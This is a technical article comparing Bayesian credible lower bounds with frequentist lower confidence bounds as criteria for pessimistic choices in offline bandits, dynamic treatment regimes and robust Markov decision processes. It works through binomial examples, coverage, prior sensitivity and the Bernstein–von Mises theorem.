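# Bayesian and Frequentist Lower Bounds as Criteria for Pessimistic Decisions

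## What are the two ways of being pessimistic, and what does each promise?

A pessimistic decision rule ranks options by a low estimate of their value instead of the best estimate. Such rules are useful when an agent must act on limited data and overrating an option would do serious harm. There are two standard ways to produce the low estimate. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over what the truth might be, updates it on the data, and takes a low quantile of the updated distribution. A frequentist uses a formula that gives a number no higher than the truth in, say, 95% of the datasets that could have occurred, whatever the truth is. The two numbers are usually close on large datasets. On small ones they can lead to different choices, and they have different interpretations even when they agree.

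### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Both kinds of bound apply to the offline decision problem, in which an agent must use a fixed dataset to choose an action or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and cannot collect more data first. The problem comes up in medicine, agriculture and robotics, where experiments are slow or expensive. In its simplest form, the agent has a few options, each with an unknown mean reward and a record of past rewards.

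The value of an option is that mean reward, a fixed number that the agent does not know. More data reduce the agent's uncertainty about this number but not the randomness of each trial. For example, an option known to succeed 62% of the time still fails 38% of the time. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use the standard names, epistemic for the first kind of uncertainty and aleatoric for the second. The lower bounds discussed here guard only against epistemic uncertainty.

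Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option the agent chose. An agent that picks an option worth 0.5 when the best is worth 0.62 has a regret of 0.12.

The greedy rule chooses the option with the highest estimated mean. A high estimate can come from a good option or from good luck, and choosing the maximum selects for both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option's true value is on average below its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In one of its examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that believes it will overestimate the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

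The effect is worst when some options have much less data than others. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) construct a case in which the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains only one trial of a poor option and that trial gave 1, the greedy rule picks that option. More data on the best option does not fix this. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there are problems in which the best option supplies over 90% of the data and the greedy rule still has an expected regret of almost 0.3, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. They fix this by subtracting from each observed mean a penalty that is larger for options with fewer trials. The result is a lower bound for each option, and the agent picks the option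 with the highest lower bound.

### Two statements about one inequality

Suppose an agent has a known option that succeeds 62% of the time, with a record long enough that this rate is not in doubt. A new option has succeeded in nine of ten trials. Let θ be the new option's true success rate, D the data from those trials, and L(D) a lower bound on θ computed from D. A greedy agent compares 0.9 with 0.62 and switches. A pessimistic agent switches only if L(D) is above 0.62.

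A Bayesian agent computes L(D) from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that describes its uncertainty before accounting for the trials. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each candidate rate by the probability of the data under that rate, then rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data. L(D) is a credible lower bound, which is a low quantile of the posterior. At the 95% level it is the 5% quantile, which has 5% of the posterior probability below it.

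A frequentist treats θ as a fixed, unknown number and assigns no probabilities to it. The dataset varies instead, since another ten trials of the same option might have given seven successes, or ten. Coverage is the share of repeated datasets, for one fixed θ, in which a lower bound computed from the data is at or below θ. A lower confidence bound (LCB) comes from a procedure whose coverage is at least a stated level, such as 95%, for every possible value of θ.

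With δ for the error the agent will tolerate, 5% in the example, the two requirements are:

Bayesian: P( θ ≥ L(D) | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Frequentist: P( L(D) ≤ θ | θ ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every possible θ

Both lines have the same event inside the brackets but differ in what follows the vertical bar, which is what the probability takes as given. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, a paper on robust policies for reinforcement learning, explain that under Bayesian assumptions the true model is the random variable and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset, while in the frequentist approach the dataset is the random variable and the guarantee is conditional on the true model. In the example, the Bayesian holds "nine out of ten" fixed and asks which rates could have produced it, so L(D) is a fixed number. The frequentist holds the rate θ fixed and imagines repeating the ten trials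 many times, so L(D) varies from one repetition to the next.

The words "for every possible θ" make the frequentist requirement a worst-case one. The agent does not know θ, so a formula that worked for high rates but failed for low ones would be no use to it. The Bayesian requirement needs no such clause because the prior already weights each rate, but this makes the Bayesian statement only as good as the prior.

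Regret also has a frequentist and a Bayesian version. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the truth and average regret over random datasets. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) fixes the dataset and studies how regret varies with the truth under the posterior. Like much of the Bayesian work it cites, the paper uses "LCB" for an option's posterior mean minus a multiple of its posterior standard deviation. This is a credible lower bound despite the name, and its construction does not guarantee coverage for every possible truth.

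### Three bounds for nine successes in ten

Many methods satisfy the frequentist requirement. The crudest common one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of n independent observations between 0 and 1. The chance that such an average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 0.387 for ten trials. The Hoeffding lower bound is therefore 0.9 − 0.387 = 0.513.

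The exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the fact that each trial is either a success or a failure, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. It rules out every success rate that would make a result at least as good as the observed one too unlikely. If the true rate is p, the probability of nine or more successes in ten trials is 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰. This equals 0.05 at p = 0.606, and any smaller rate would produce nine or more successes less than 5% of the time, so 0.606 is the 95% lower bound.

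For the Bayesian bound the agent has to pick a prior, and the simplest is the uniform one, which spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After nine successes and one failure the posterior density is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ). This is the Beta(10, 2) distribution, with mean 0.833 and 5% quantile 0.636. (Another prior would give another bound.)

| Criterion at the 95% level | Lower bound for the new option | Choice against a known 0.62 |
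|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.513 | keep the known option |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.606 | keep the known option |
| 5% posterior quantile, uniform prior | 0.636 | switch |

The last two rows disagree only narrowly. If the new option's rate were exactly 0.62, nine or more successes would turn up 6.0% of the time, which is not rare enough for the frequentist to rule that rate out. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is below 0.62 is 4.0%, which is small enough for the Bayesian to go ahead. The two percentages measure different things and happen to fall on opposite sides of 5%, but the algebra behind them is almost the same. As Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, the Clopper–Pearson limit is a quantile of a Beta distribution. In the example, it is the 5% quantile of Beta(9, 2), while the Bayesian limit under the uniform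 prior is the 5% quantile of Beta(10, 2). The whole gap between the two limits, 0.606 and 0.636, comes from one imaginary success.

Hoeffding's bound is much looser. Even ten successes in ten trials would raise it only to 0.613, so an agent that used it could not switch after ten trials, whatever the results. This is a weakness of the inequality and not of the frequentist requirement, since the Clopper–Pearson bound after ten straight successes is 0.741. Comparisons between "Bayesian" and "frequentist" pessimism often use a loose frequentist bound, so it is worth checking which one was used.

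### How often the Bayesian bound holds

A frequentist can treat the uniform-prior bound as just a formula and calculate its coverage. The calculation is short because ten trials can produce only eleven success counts. The bound is 0.0047 after no successes, 0.033 after one, 0.530 after eight, 0.636 after nine and 0.762 after ten. For any true rate, the coverage is the total probability of the counts whose bound is at or below that rate.

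If the true rate is 0.63, the bound is too high only when the trials give nine or ten successes. This happens with probability 6.8%, so the coverage is 93.2%, slightly below the nominal 95%. If the true rate is 0.64, only ten successes cause an error, and the coverage jumps to 98.8%. Brown and colleagues show that coverage oscillates in this way for every non-randomised bound on a success rate, because counts are whole numbers.

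The shortfall is much larger when the true rate is near zero. Even when all ten trials fail, the uniform-prior bound is 0.0047 rather than zero, because a continuous posterior must have 5% of its probability below the bound. If the true rate is below 0.0047, the bound is too high for every possible dataset, so its coverage is zero.

| True rate | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform-prior bound |
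|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | over 99.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| 0.033 | over 99.9% | 95.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 0.63 | 100% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Brown and colleagues found the same collapse near the ends of the scale for the related Jeffreys prior. They corrected it by manually setting the lower limit to zero when there are no successes or exactly one. This works, but the adjusted limit no longer follows from the prior.

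What the Bayesian bound does guarantee is coverage on average, with the prior supplying the weights. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove this in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, a paper for particle physicists, and the reason is easy to see. Imagine drawing a rate from the prior, then ten trials at that rate, and repeating this a great many times. Sort the resulting pairs of rate and dataset by dataset. Within each pile the rates follow the posterior, so 95% of them lie at or above the bound. Hence the bound holds in 95% of all pairs. Now sort the same pairs by rate instead. Within each pile the share of successes for the bound is the coverage at that rate, C(θ). The overall share has not changed, so with π(θ) for the prior density,

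∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ = 1 − δ.

In the ten-trial example, average coverage is exactly 95%. The uniform-prior bound never exceeds 0.762, so coverage is 100% for every rate above that, nearly a quarter of the scale. This offsets the poor coverage at lower rates.

Whether average coverage is enough depends on the mix of problems the agent faces. If it faces a long run of new options whose true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the uniform-prior bound will be too high one time in twenty, as intended. If the options all have true rates near 3%, as might happen with treatments for a stubborn disease, the bound will be too high more than one time in four. Haußmann and colleagues point out that credible intervals do not guarantee frequentist coverage, and that coverage averaged over a prior is different from coverage at each true value. Heinrich and colleagues partly defend averaging. They argue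 that the location of the dips in coverage depends on the details of an experiment, so a true value that falls in a dip in one experiment will probably not fall in one in the next. They add that most frequentists in their field do not accept this argument. It would not help much in the example anyway, because the shortfall at low rates comes from the prior as well as from the whole-number counts.

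The two kinds of bound can also coincide. For a count of rare events with no background, Heinrich and colleagues find that a flat prior on the event rate gives the same 90% upper limits as the frequentist method (2.30 after no events, 3.89 after one), and that coverage never falls below 90%.

More data narrows the gap between a credible interval's coverage and its nominal level. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) recounts a theorem that Hartigan published in 1966, which says that the coverage of a two-sided credible interval at a given truth differs from the nominal level by less than a/n, where n is the sample size and a is some constant. The error of a lower bound generally shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, because errors at the two ends of an interval partly cancel and a lower bound has only one end. The gap also does not close for all truths at once. Even after n failures in n trials, the uniform-prior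 bound is about 0.051/(n + 1), so with a thousand trials the coverage is zero for any true rate below 0.00005.

The frequentist bound keeps its guarantee in the worst case, but at most true rates it is more cautious than it needs to be. At a true rate of 0.63, the Clopper–Pearson bound holds in 99% of datasets when the agent asked for 95%, and it kept the agent from switching in the example. Brown and colleagues call the two-sided version wastefully conservative, unless one insists on at least the nominal coverage at every true rate. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, finds that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is longer on average than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n. Some regulators still require exact intervals, and Thulin thinks the choice is reasonable for success rates, where one can often be sure that the binomial model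 is accurate.

### What coverage leaves open about the dataset in hand

Suppose an agent sees nine successes in ten trials and computes a 95% lower bound of 0.606. The frequentist guarantee does not imply that the true rate is at least 0.606 with probability 95%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the procedure, which has a success rate over repeated datasets, from the particular result, which is either right or wrong. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, agreed. Asked whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed, he replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative". He offered confidence intervals as a rule of behaviour that limits how often one errs in the long run.

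The guarantee of a 95% lower confidence bound applies to an option named in advance, but not necessarily to one selected because its bound is highest. Suppose an agent computes separate bounds for twenty options and picks the option with the highest bound. If the bounds fail independently, 5% of the time each, at least one is too high in 64% of datasets, and a bound that is too high is more likely than the others to be the highest. This is a milder form of the optimizer's curse. Rashidinejad and colleagues deal with it by enlarging the penalty so that the bounds hold for all options at once. With two options, their formula would lower the new option's bound from 0.513 to 0.432. A Bayesian makes no such correction. The posterior is conditional on the whole dataset, and therefore on any choice based on it, so selecting an option doesn't change what its credible bound means, provided that the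 prior was right.

Another difficulty is that, even with a single bound and no selection, the data may contain a sign that the procedure is doing better or worse than its average. Ronald Fisher called attention to groups of datasets that can be identified in this way, now known as relevant subsets. Morey and colleagues illustrate them with a version of a classical example. A submersible ten metres long is lost on the sea floor, and its rescue hatch is at the middle of the hull, at an unknown position θ. Two bubbles rise independently from random points along the hull, so each is equally likely to come up anywhere within five metres of θ. The rescuers want an interval for θ.

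One 50% confidence interval runs from one bubble to the other. Each bubble is equally likely to fall on either side of the hatch, so half the time they fall on opposite sides and the interval contains θ, wherever θ is. Another interval extends 1.46 metres either side of the bubbles' midpoint, and it also has exactly 50% coverage.

Suppose the bubbles come up half a metre apart. Their midpoint is then equally likely to be anywhere within 4.75 metres of the hatch. The stretch between the bubbles extends only 0.25 metres either side of the midpoint, so at this spacing it contains the hatch about 5% of the time. The fixed-width interval contains it about 31% of the time. If the bubbles are nine metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, and both intervals are certain to contain the hatch. The rescuers can see the distance, so they would be ignoring something they know if they quoted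 50% in either case.

Lower bounds behave the same way. The position of the left-hand bubble is a 75% lower confidence bound for the hatch, since it is too high only when both bubbles lie to the right of the hatch. This bound holds 53% of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart, and always when they are five metres or more apart. The problem also occurs outside contrived examples. Morey and colleagues point to work by Buehler and others on the ordinary Student's t interval for a mean, which covers the truth more often when it is wide than when it is narrow. An agent that relies on such bounds is least protected when the data look most precise.

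Morey and colleagues know of two general ways to avoid this problem. One is to refuse, as Neyman did, to attach any probability to a particular interval. The other is to condition on all the data, as a Bayesian does. With a flat prior on the hatch's position, the central half of the posterior contains the hatch 50% of the time at every spacing of the bubbles, and also 50% of the time at every true position, so in this problem it meets both the Bayesian and frequentist requirements. Heinrich and colleagues warn that, outside a handful of special cases, no prior yields intervals with both constant posterior probability and constant coverage.

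## How much does a credible lower bound depend on the prior?

In the running example, an agent with a uniform prior switches to the new option because the new option's lower bound, 0.636, is just above the known option's 0.62. An agent with another prior might not switch. Beta priors are the easiest to compare because updating them takes only addition. As *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) sets out, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior followed by *r* successes in *n* trials gives a Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*) posterior, so the prior has the same effect as *a* extra successes and *b* extra failures. The table gives the 5% posterior quantile under five priors.

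| Prior | No trials | 9 successes in 10 | 90 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5), sceptical | 0.251 | 0.524 | 0.81 |
| Beta(0, 1), improper | 0 | 0.606 | 0.84 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.050 | 0.636 | 0.84 |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 0.006 | 0.669 | 0.84 |
| Beta(20, 1), optimistic | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.86 |

The sceptical prior puts most of its weight on rates near one half, which might suit an agent that has seen many promising options turn out mediocre. This agent does not switch after nine successes in ten trials. It would need thirteen successes in a row, whereas an agent with the uniform prior needs six. The sceptical prior also gives little weight to very low rates, so before any trials its lower bound is five times the uniform prior's. After a hundred trials, the five bounds are close together and all well above 0.62.

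### The exact frequentist bound is also a posterior quantile

In the Beta(0, 1) row, the bound after nine successes in ten is 0.606, which is also the Clopper–Pearson bound. The two bounds agree for every possible count.

To see why, imagine simulating ten trials by drawing ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting each number below the true rate p as a success. Nine or more successes occur exactly when the ninth-smallest number is below p. That number has a Beta(9, 2) distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is the 5% quantile of Beta(9, 2). As *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out, Beta(9, 2) is also the posterior after nine successes and one failure under a Beta(0, 1) prior.

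The density of Beta(0, 1) is proportional to 1/θ. It gives rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as much weight as rates between 0.1 and 1, and the total weight near zero is infinite. The prior is therefore improper, meaning that it is not a probability distribution, but the posterior is one after the first success. With no successes, the posterior has no quantiles, and the bound is set to zero by convention. Thulin describes the exact interval as the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. The lower limit, however, removes only the uniform prior's imaginary success and keeps its imaginary failure. The upper limit does the opposite and corresponds to Beta(1, 0), so no single prior gives both ends of the interval.

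A frequentist can use the bound without believing that most options almost never succeed. The bound is this low because of the coverage requirement. If the true rate is just below 0.606, nine or more successes occur almost 5% of the time, so any higher bound after nine successes would violate the requirement for some true rate. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) extends the exact method to rewards with more than two possible values. In its experiments, some one-sided coverages equal the nominal level, so the extended bound cannot be improved in general either.

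### An option that nobody has tried

With no data, the posterior is the prior, and the credible lower bound is the prior's own 5% quantile. Under the uniform prior this is 0.05, so the agent does not choose the untried option. Under Beta(20, 1) it is 0.861, and an agent that ranks options by this bound would give up the known option without any evidence, even though the bound is meant to be pessimistic. A low quantile guards only against the uncertainty in the prior, and this prior contains very little. Even after five failures in a row, the new option's bound would still be above 0.62, and in an offline problem the agent cannot run those trials before choosing.

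With no data on an option, the frequentist bound has to be a constant that is at or below the true success rate, whatever that rate is. The only such constant is zero, the lowest possible success rate. An untried option therefore never beats an option with a positive lower bound. This protects an agent that knows nothing about the option, but it is wasteful if the agent has good reasons to expect the option to work.

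### When more data removes the difference

The last column of the table illustrates a general result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, explains that if a smooth model has finitely many parameters and the sample is large, the distribution of the posterior around its mean is close to the distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable) around the truth. Both are approximately normal, with the same variance. A 95% credible bound therefore has coverage of about 95%, and Bayesians and frequentists can use each other's bounds.

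The prior drops out because each observation adds a term to the log-likelihood, while the prior contributes only one term in total. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on a stretch of parameter values about 1/√n wide. A continuous prior is almost constant over such a short stretch, and constants cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. For an observed success rate p̂, the 95% lower bound approaches

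L ≈ p̂ − 1.645 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

After 90 successes in 100 trials this gives 0.851, close to most of the bounds in the table. After 9 successes in 10 trials it gives 0.744, which is higher than every bound in that column except the optimistic one. Ten trials are too few for the theorem to be useful here.

The standard theorem requires independent observations and a model that contains the true distribution. Different parameter values must give different distributions of data. The likelihood must be smooth, with a non-singular Fisher information matrix, which roughly means that the data are informative about every parameter. The prior must have a continuous, positive density around the true value, since no amount of data can restore a value that the prior rules out. The true value must also not lie at the edge of its range, which is why the coverage of the uniform-prior bound could fall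 sharply for success rates close to zero.

Under some priors, credible and confidence lower bounds converge faster as the sample grows. In 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that, for continuous data and a single parameter, the coverage error of a lower bound under the Jeffreys prior shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Statisticians call such priors probability-matching. The Jeffreys density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which for a success rate gives Beta(½, ½). Because counts are discrete, coverage still jumps as the true rate changes. With ten trials, the Jeffreys bound holds in 90.4% of datasets at a true rate of 0.66 and in 98.2% at 0.67. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* contrasts the Jeffreys bound, which avoids a systematic bias in coverage, with the Wilson interval, a common normal approximation whose lower bound fails too often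 at low rates and not often enough at high ones.

A matching prior is chosen for its coverage, not to represent what the agent knows, so it can depend on when the agent planned to stop collecting data. Suppose the ten trials were nine successes followed by a failure. If the agent had planned to stop at the first failure instead of after ten trials, the Fisher information would be different, and so would the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys bound would rise from 0.669 to 0.730. The exact frequentist bound would also rise, from 0.606 to 0.717, because coverage depends on which datasets could have occurred. A fixed uniform prior gives 0.636 under either plan. With several unknown parameters, the matching prior also depends on which quantity the agent wants to bound.

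### A credible bound with a frequentist guarantee

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules that choose a patient's treatment at each stage from the patient's history so far. In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) learn such rules from existing medical records and use the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to claim that a credible bound has frequentist validity. Frequentist methods of this kind usually multiply the penalty for uncertainty by a constant that the user must choose, and in their simulations one leading method was very sensitive to that constant. To avoid tuning the constant, they replace it with a credible level of 90% or 95%.

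For a single stage, the method starts with a Bayesian model that predicts the mean reward from the patient's condition and the treatment. Zhou and colleagues approximate the posterior over the model's parameters by a normal distribution and take an ellipsoid that contains 95% of that distribution. For each condition and treatment, the lower bound is the smallest mean reward predicted by any parameter values in the ellipsoid. The rule picks the treatment with the highest bound. If the true parameters are inside the ellipsoid, the bounds hold for all conditions and treatments at once. For several stages, the method works backwards from the last one.

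Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the number of patients grows, all the bounds hold at once in at least 95% of repeated datasets. Their assumptions are essentially the conditions of the theorem, and some of these are hard to meet in the cases where pessimism matters most. If doctors never gave a treatment to some kind of patient, and the model has a separate parameter for that combination, the Fisher information is singular and the proof does not apply. If they gave it rarely, the proof applies only once there are many such cases. Zhou and colleagues also give a finite-sample version, in which the probability is at least 95% minus C/√n, but no value for C. With 1,000 patients, a C of 1.6 would double the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 5% to 10%.

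The neural networks in their experiments are further from the theory. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its predictions, so different parameter values do not always give different distributions. The algorithm also approximates the minimum over the ellipsoid by the lowest prediction among random posterior samples, 10,000 of them in the experiments. The proof lets the number of samples go to infinity. For a sense of scale, take a linear model with 300 parameters. The exact minimum is about 18 posterior standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest of 10,000 samples is typically only about four below. That is ample for one patient and one treatment, but it is not the simultaneous bound in the theorem. (For linear models the exact minimum has a formula, so sampling is unnecessary.)

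The multi-stage proof also assumes that the data used at each stage are independent, and Zhou and colleagues leave misspecified models to future work. On intensive-care records, their method had a higher estimated average reward than both a rule without pessimism and a rival pessimistic method. This comparison evaluates the treatment rule, not the coverage of its bounds.

### When the difference remains

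A large dataset does not reduce the prior's influence on an option's credible bound if few of the records are about that option. With a million trials of one treatment and three of another, the prior still largely determines the second treatment's bound, unless the model uses results from the first treatment to estimate the effect of the second.

Very low quantiles also stay sensitive to the prior for longer as data accumulate. The theorem limits the absolute error in posterior probabilities, and an error of half a percentage point matters little at the 5% quantile but a great deal at the 0.1% quantile. For example, compare a uniform prior on rates from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior on rates from 0.5 to 1. After nine successes in ten, the 5% quantiles are 0.636 and 0.643, but the 0.1% quantiles are 0.413 and 0.509. An agent that chooses a very low quantile because failure would be disastrous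 therefore relies on the part of the posterior that the data have influenced least.

The theorem can fail altogether in models with infinitely many parameters, which arise when the unknown is a whole curve, such as the effect of a drug at every age. A curve can be written as an infinite list of coefficients, one for each wave frequency. Freedman assumes that the agent observes every coefficient with independent normal noise of variance 1/n. Under the prior, the coefficients are independent and normal with mean zero, and their variances shrink at higher frequencies. The estimate is the posterior mean, which pulls each observed coefficient towards zero.

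Freedman then compares the Bayesian and frequentist distributions of the squared distance between the estimate and the true curve. The Bayesian treats the data as fixed and the curve as uncertain, so all of the variation comes from the curve. The frequentist treats the curve as fixed, which turns some of that variation into a bias that is the same in every repeated dataset of a given size. Freedman proves that as the sample size grows, this bias term varies arbitrarily far in both directions relative to the posterior's spread. A credible set around the estimate therefore almost always misses the true curve at some sample sizes and almost always contains it at others.

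This holds for almost every curve drawn from the prior, so having the right prior does not prevent it. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 95%, but coverage at one particular curve does not converge as the sample grows. Most of the difficulty already appears when n observations are used to estimate √n parameters, for instance 10,000 observations and 100 parameters. Freedman concludes that anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such problems has to compute it.

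One repair is to use a prior slightly rougher than the true curve. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that standard normal priors can give coverage that tends to zero in this model, and that a little extra roughness restores it. But the smoothness of the true curve is not known in advance, so in practice people estimate it from the data. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, examine the coverage of the resulting credible sets.

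They construct curves, which they call "inconvenient truths", for which the method fails. These curves have long runs of zero coefficients. With a given amount of data, only the coefficients up to some frequency stand out from the noise. If that frequency falls at the end of a run of zeros, the curve looks smoother than it is, and the credible set comes out too narrow. Coverage tends to zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes.

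Szabó and colleagues also prove a positive result for curves with a "polished tail". For every sufficiently high frequency N, the squared coefficients of such a curve beyond N must add up to no more than a fixed multiple of their sum between N and 2N (or another fixed multiple of N). Multiplying the radius of the credible set by a large enough constant makes its coverage of these curves tend to 100%. The priors in the study give probability one to curves that meet this condition from some frequency onwards, so anyone who believes the prior should accept the condition. Others have to assume it, because the noise hides the coefficients it concerns.

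*The Annals of Statistics* printed the study with several replies, including three titled *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*. Nickl (2014) objects that in applications nobody knows how large the constant should be, and points to credible sets of a different shape that have exactly the right coverage in the limit. Nickl adds that frequentists are limited too, since no method can cover curves of every smoothness while keeping its sets as small as each smoothness allows. Ghosal (2015) suggests raising the credible level as the sample grows, which removes the mismatch in the limit. Rousseau (2015) sees coverage as a way to learn how the prior affects the results, because in a large model nobody can specify a prior fully from their own beliefs or trace all its effects. Szabó and colleagues report in *Rejoinder to discussions* (2015) that putting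 a prior on the smoothness, instead of estimating it, leads to the same failures.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) shows that suitably enlarged credible sets can have valid coverage in the limit even in these models, and presents this result as a refutation of Freedman's lesson. The agreement is weaker than in the original theorem, where the credible set needs no enlargement.

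A pessimistic agent often needs a bound on only one number, such as an option's mean reward, and this is easier than covering a whole curve. Bickel and Kleijn (2012), in *The semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, give conditions under which the theorem holds for a parameter of interest even though the rest of the model is infinite-dimensional. But with the prior over entire probability distributions studied in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021), bias can keep the coverage of a credible interval for a mean away from the nominal level, however large the sample. Avoiding this requires at least that the number of distinct values in the data grow more slowly than √n.

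When the model does not contain the truth, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but its width may no longer match the actual error of the estimate. Suppose a database contains every patient's result twice and the agent treats the copies as independent. The posterior is then too narrow by a factor of √2, and in large samples a nominal 95% lower bound holds about 88% of the time. With ten copies of each result, it holds about 70% of the time. Neither more patients nor a better prior fixes this. The Clopper–Pearson bound has the same problem, because its guarantee covers every success rate but requires the trials to be independent.

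### The case for using a prior anyway

A Bayesian can reply that a prior often contains real knowledge, which a bound has to ignore if it must hold whatever the truth is. Suppose a long record of similar options shows that their success rates follow Beta(20, 1), with an average of 0.95. An untried option is then worse than the known one only about seven times in 100,000. An agent that uses the credible bound takes the untried option, while one that uses the frequentist bound of zero keeps the known option and has an average regret of 0.33. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), which considers several intervals for comparing game-playing programs, notes that the exact interval is especially conservative when samples are small. A good prior can also add the most information when samples are small.

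A bad prior can increase regret. If the rates are in fact spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent with the Beta(20, 1) prior still takes the untried option. By the same arithmetic, its average regret is 0.19, compared with 0.07 if it had kept the known option.

The reply is therefore only as strong as the evidence for the prior. There is plenty of evidence for a prior fitted to hundreds of comparable options, but almost none for a normal prior placed on thousands of model parameters for convenience. Freedman warns Bayesians to be careful in large models "unless they are convinced of the fine details of their priors". Rousseau would accept being "slightly dishonest" by starting from credible sets of the right size, which may have less than their stated coverage for some true parameter values, and then working out for which values they can be trusted.

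In small problems, an agent can recompute the bound under each prior it finds defensible, or take the lowest bound over a set of them. If the choice is the same every time, the agent does not need to settle on a prior. In the running example, the choice depends on the prior. One more success would raise the exact frequentist bound to 0.636, which would lead to the same decision about switching as the uniform prior, but the sceptical agent's bound would still be only 0.54.

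## How do the two approaches bound the value of a whole policy?

Each option so far has had one unknown success rate. A policy for a task with many steps depends on many unknown probabilities, and small errors in them can add up. Both kinds of bound extend to this case, but the agent has to decide how to combine the uncertainties. Combining them poorly can hurt the result more than the choice between a posterior and a frequentist bound.

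### Planning against the worst plausible model

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In RiverSwim, a small benchmark, the states are six positions along a river, the actions are swimming left or right, and the task is to reach the far end. A policy's return is the expected sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, just below 1, once for each step of delay.

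Let v(s) be the return from state s onwards, known as the value function, and let p be the list of next-state probabilities after the policy's action a in s. Write p·v for the average of v over the next states, weighted by p. The value function then satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = r(s, a) + γ p·v

Petrik and Russell assume that the agent knows the rewards but must estimate the probabilities from recorded moves. A robust MDP replaces each estimated p with an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) of plausible lists. The agent plans as if an adversary will pick the worst list in the set:

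v̂(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ p·v̂ ]

The robust return is the policy's return under the worst model in the ambiguity sets, so it is at or below the true return if the sets contain the true model. Sets that contain the true model with 95% posterior probability therefore give a credible lower bound, while sets that contain it in at least 95% of repeated datasets, whatever the true model is, give a lower confidence bound.

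The equation lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. Robust MDPs are NP-hard without some such restriction, so no known algorithm solves all large instances quickly. Rectangularity makes them almost as easy to solve as ordinary MDPs, but it also lets the adversary choose the worst case for every state and action at once.

### The percentile criterion

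A Bayesian agent might prefer to work with the quantile of the return directly. This is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, applied to MDPs. It selects the policy π with the highest value of y that satisfies

P( return of π under model P ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over models drawn from the posterior. Setting δ = 0.5 maximises the median return, and setting δ = 0 maximises the worst-case return. The optimal y is a credible lower bound on the chosen policy's return, also called its value at risk.

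The agent can replace the posterior with a finite collection of N models and maximise the k-th lowest return among them, which is roughly the k/N quantile. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes this as a common use of Bayesian methods in offline reinforcement learning. At k = 1 the problem becomes a robust MDP over the whole collection, which the paper calls too conservative.

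In an ordinary MDP, the agent can work out the best action in a state from the values of the states that may follow. Under the percentile criterion, the agent has to consider all states together, because if a policy does badly in one state under certain models, it may help to choose actions elsewhere that do well under those models. Maximising the criterion is NP-hard. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, notes that exact methods had relied on mixed-integer programs and been limited to small MDPs.

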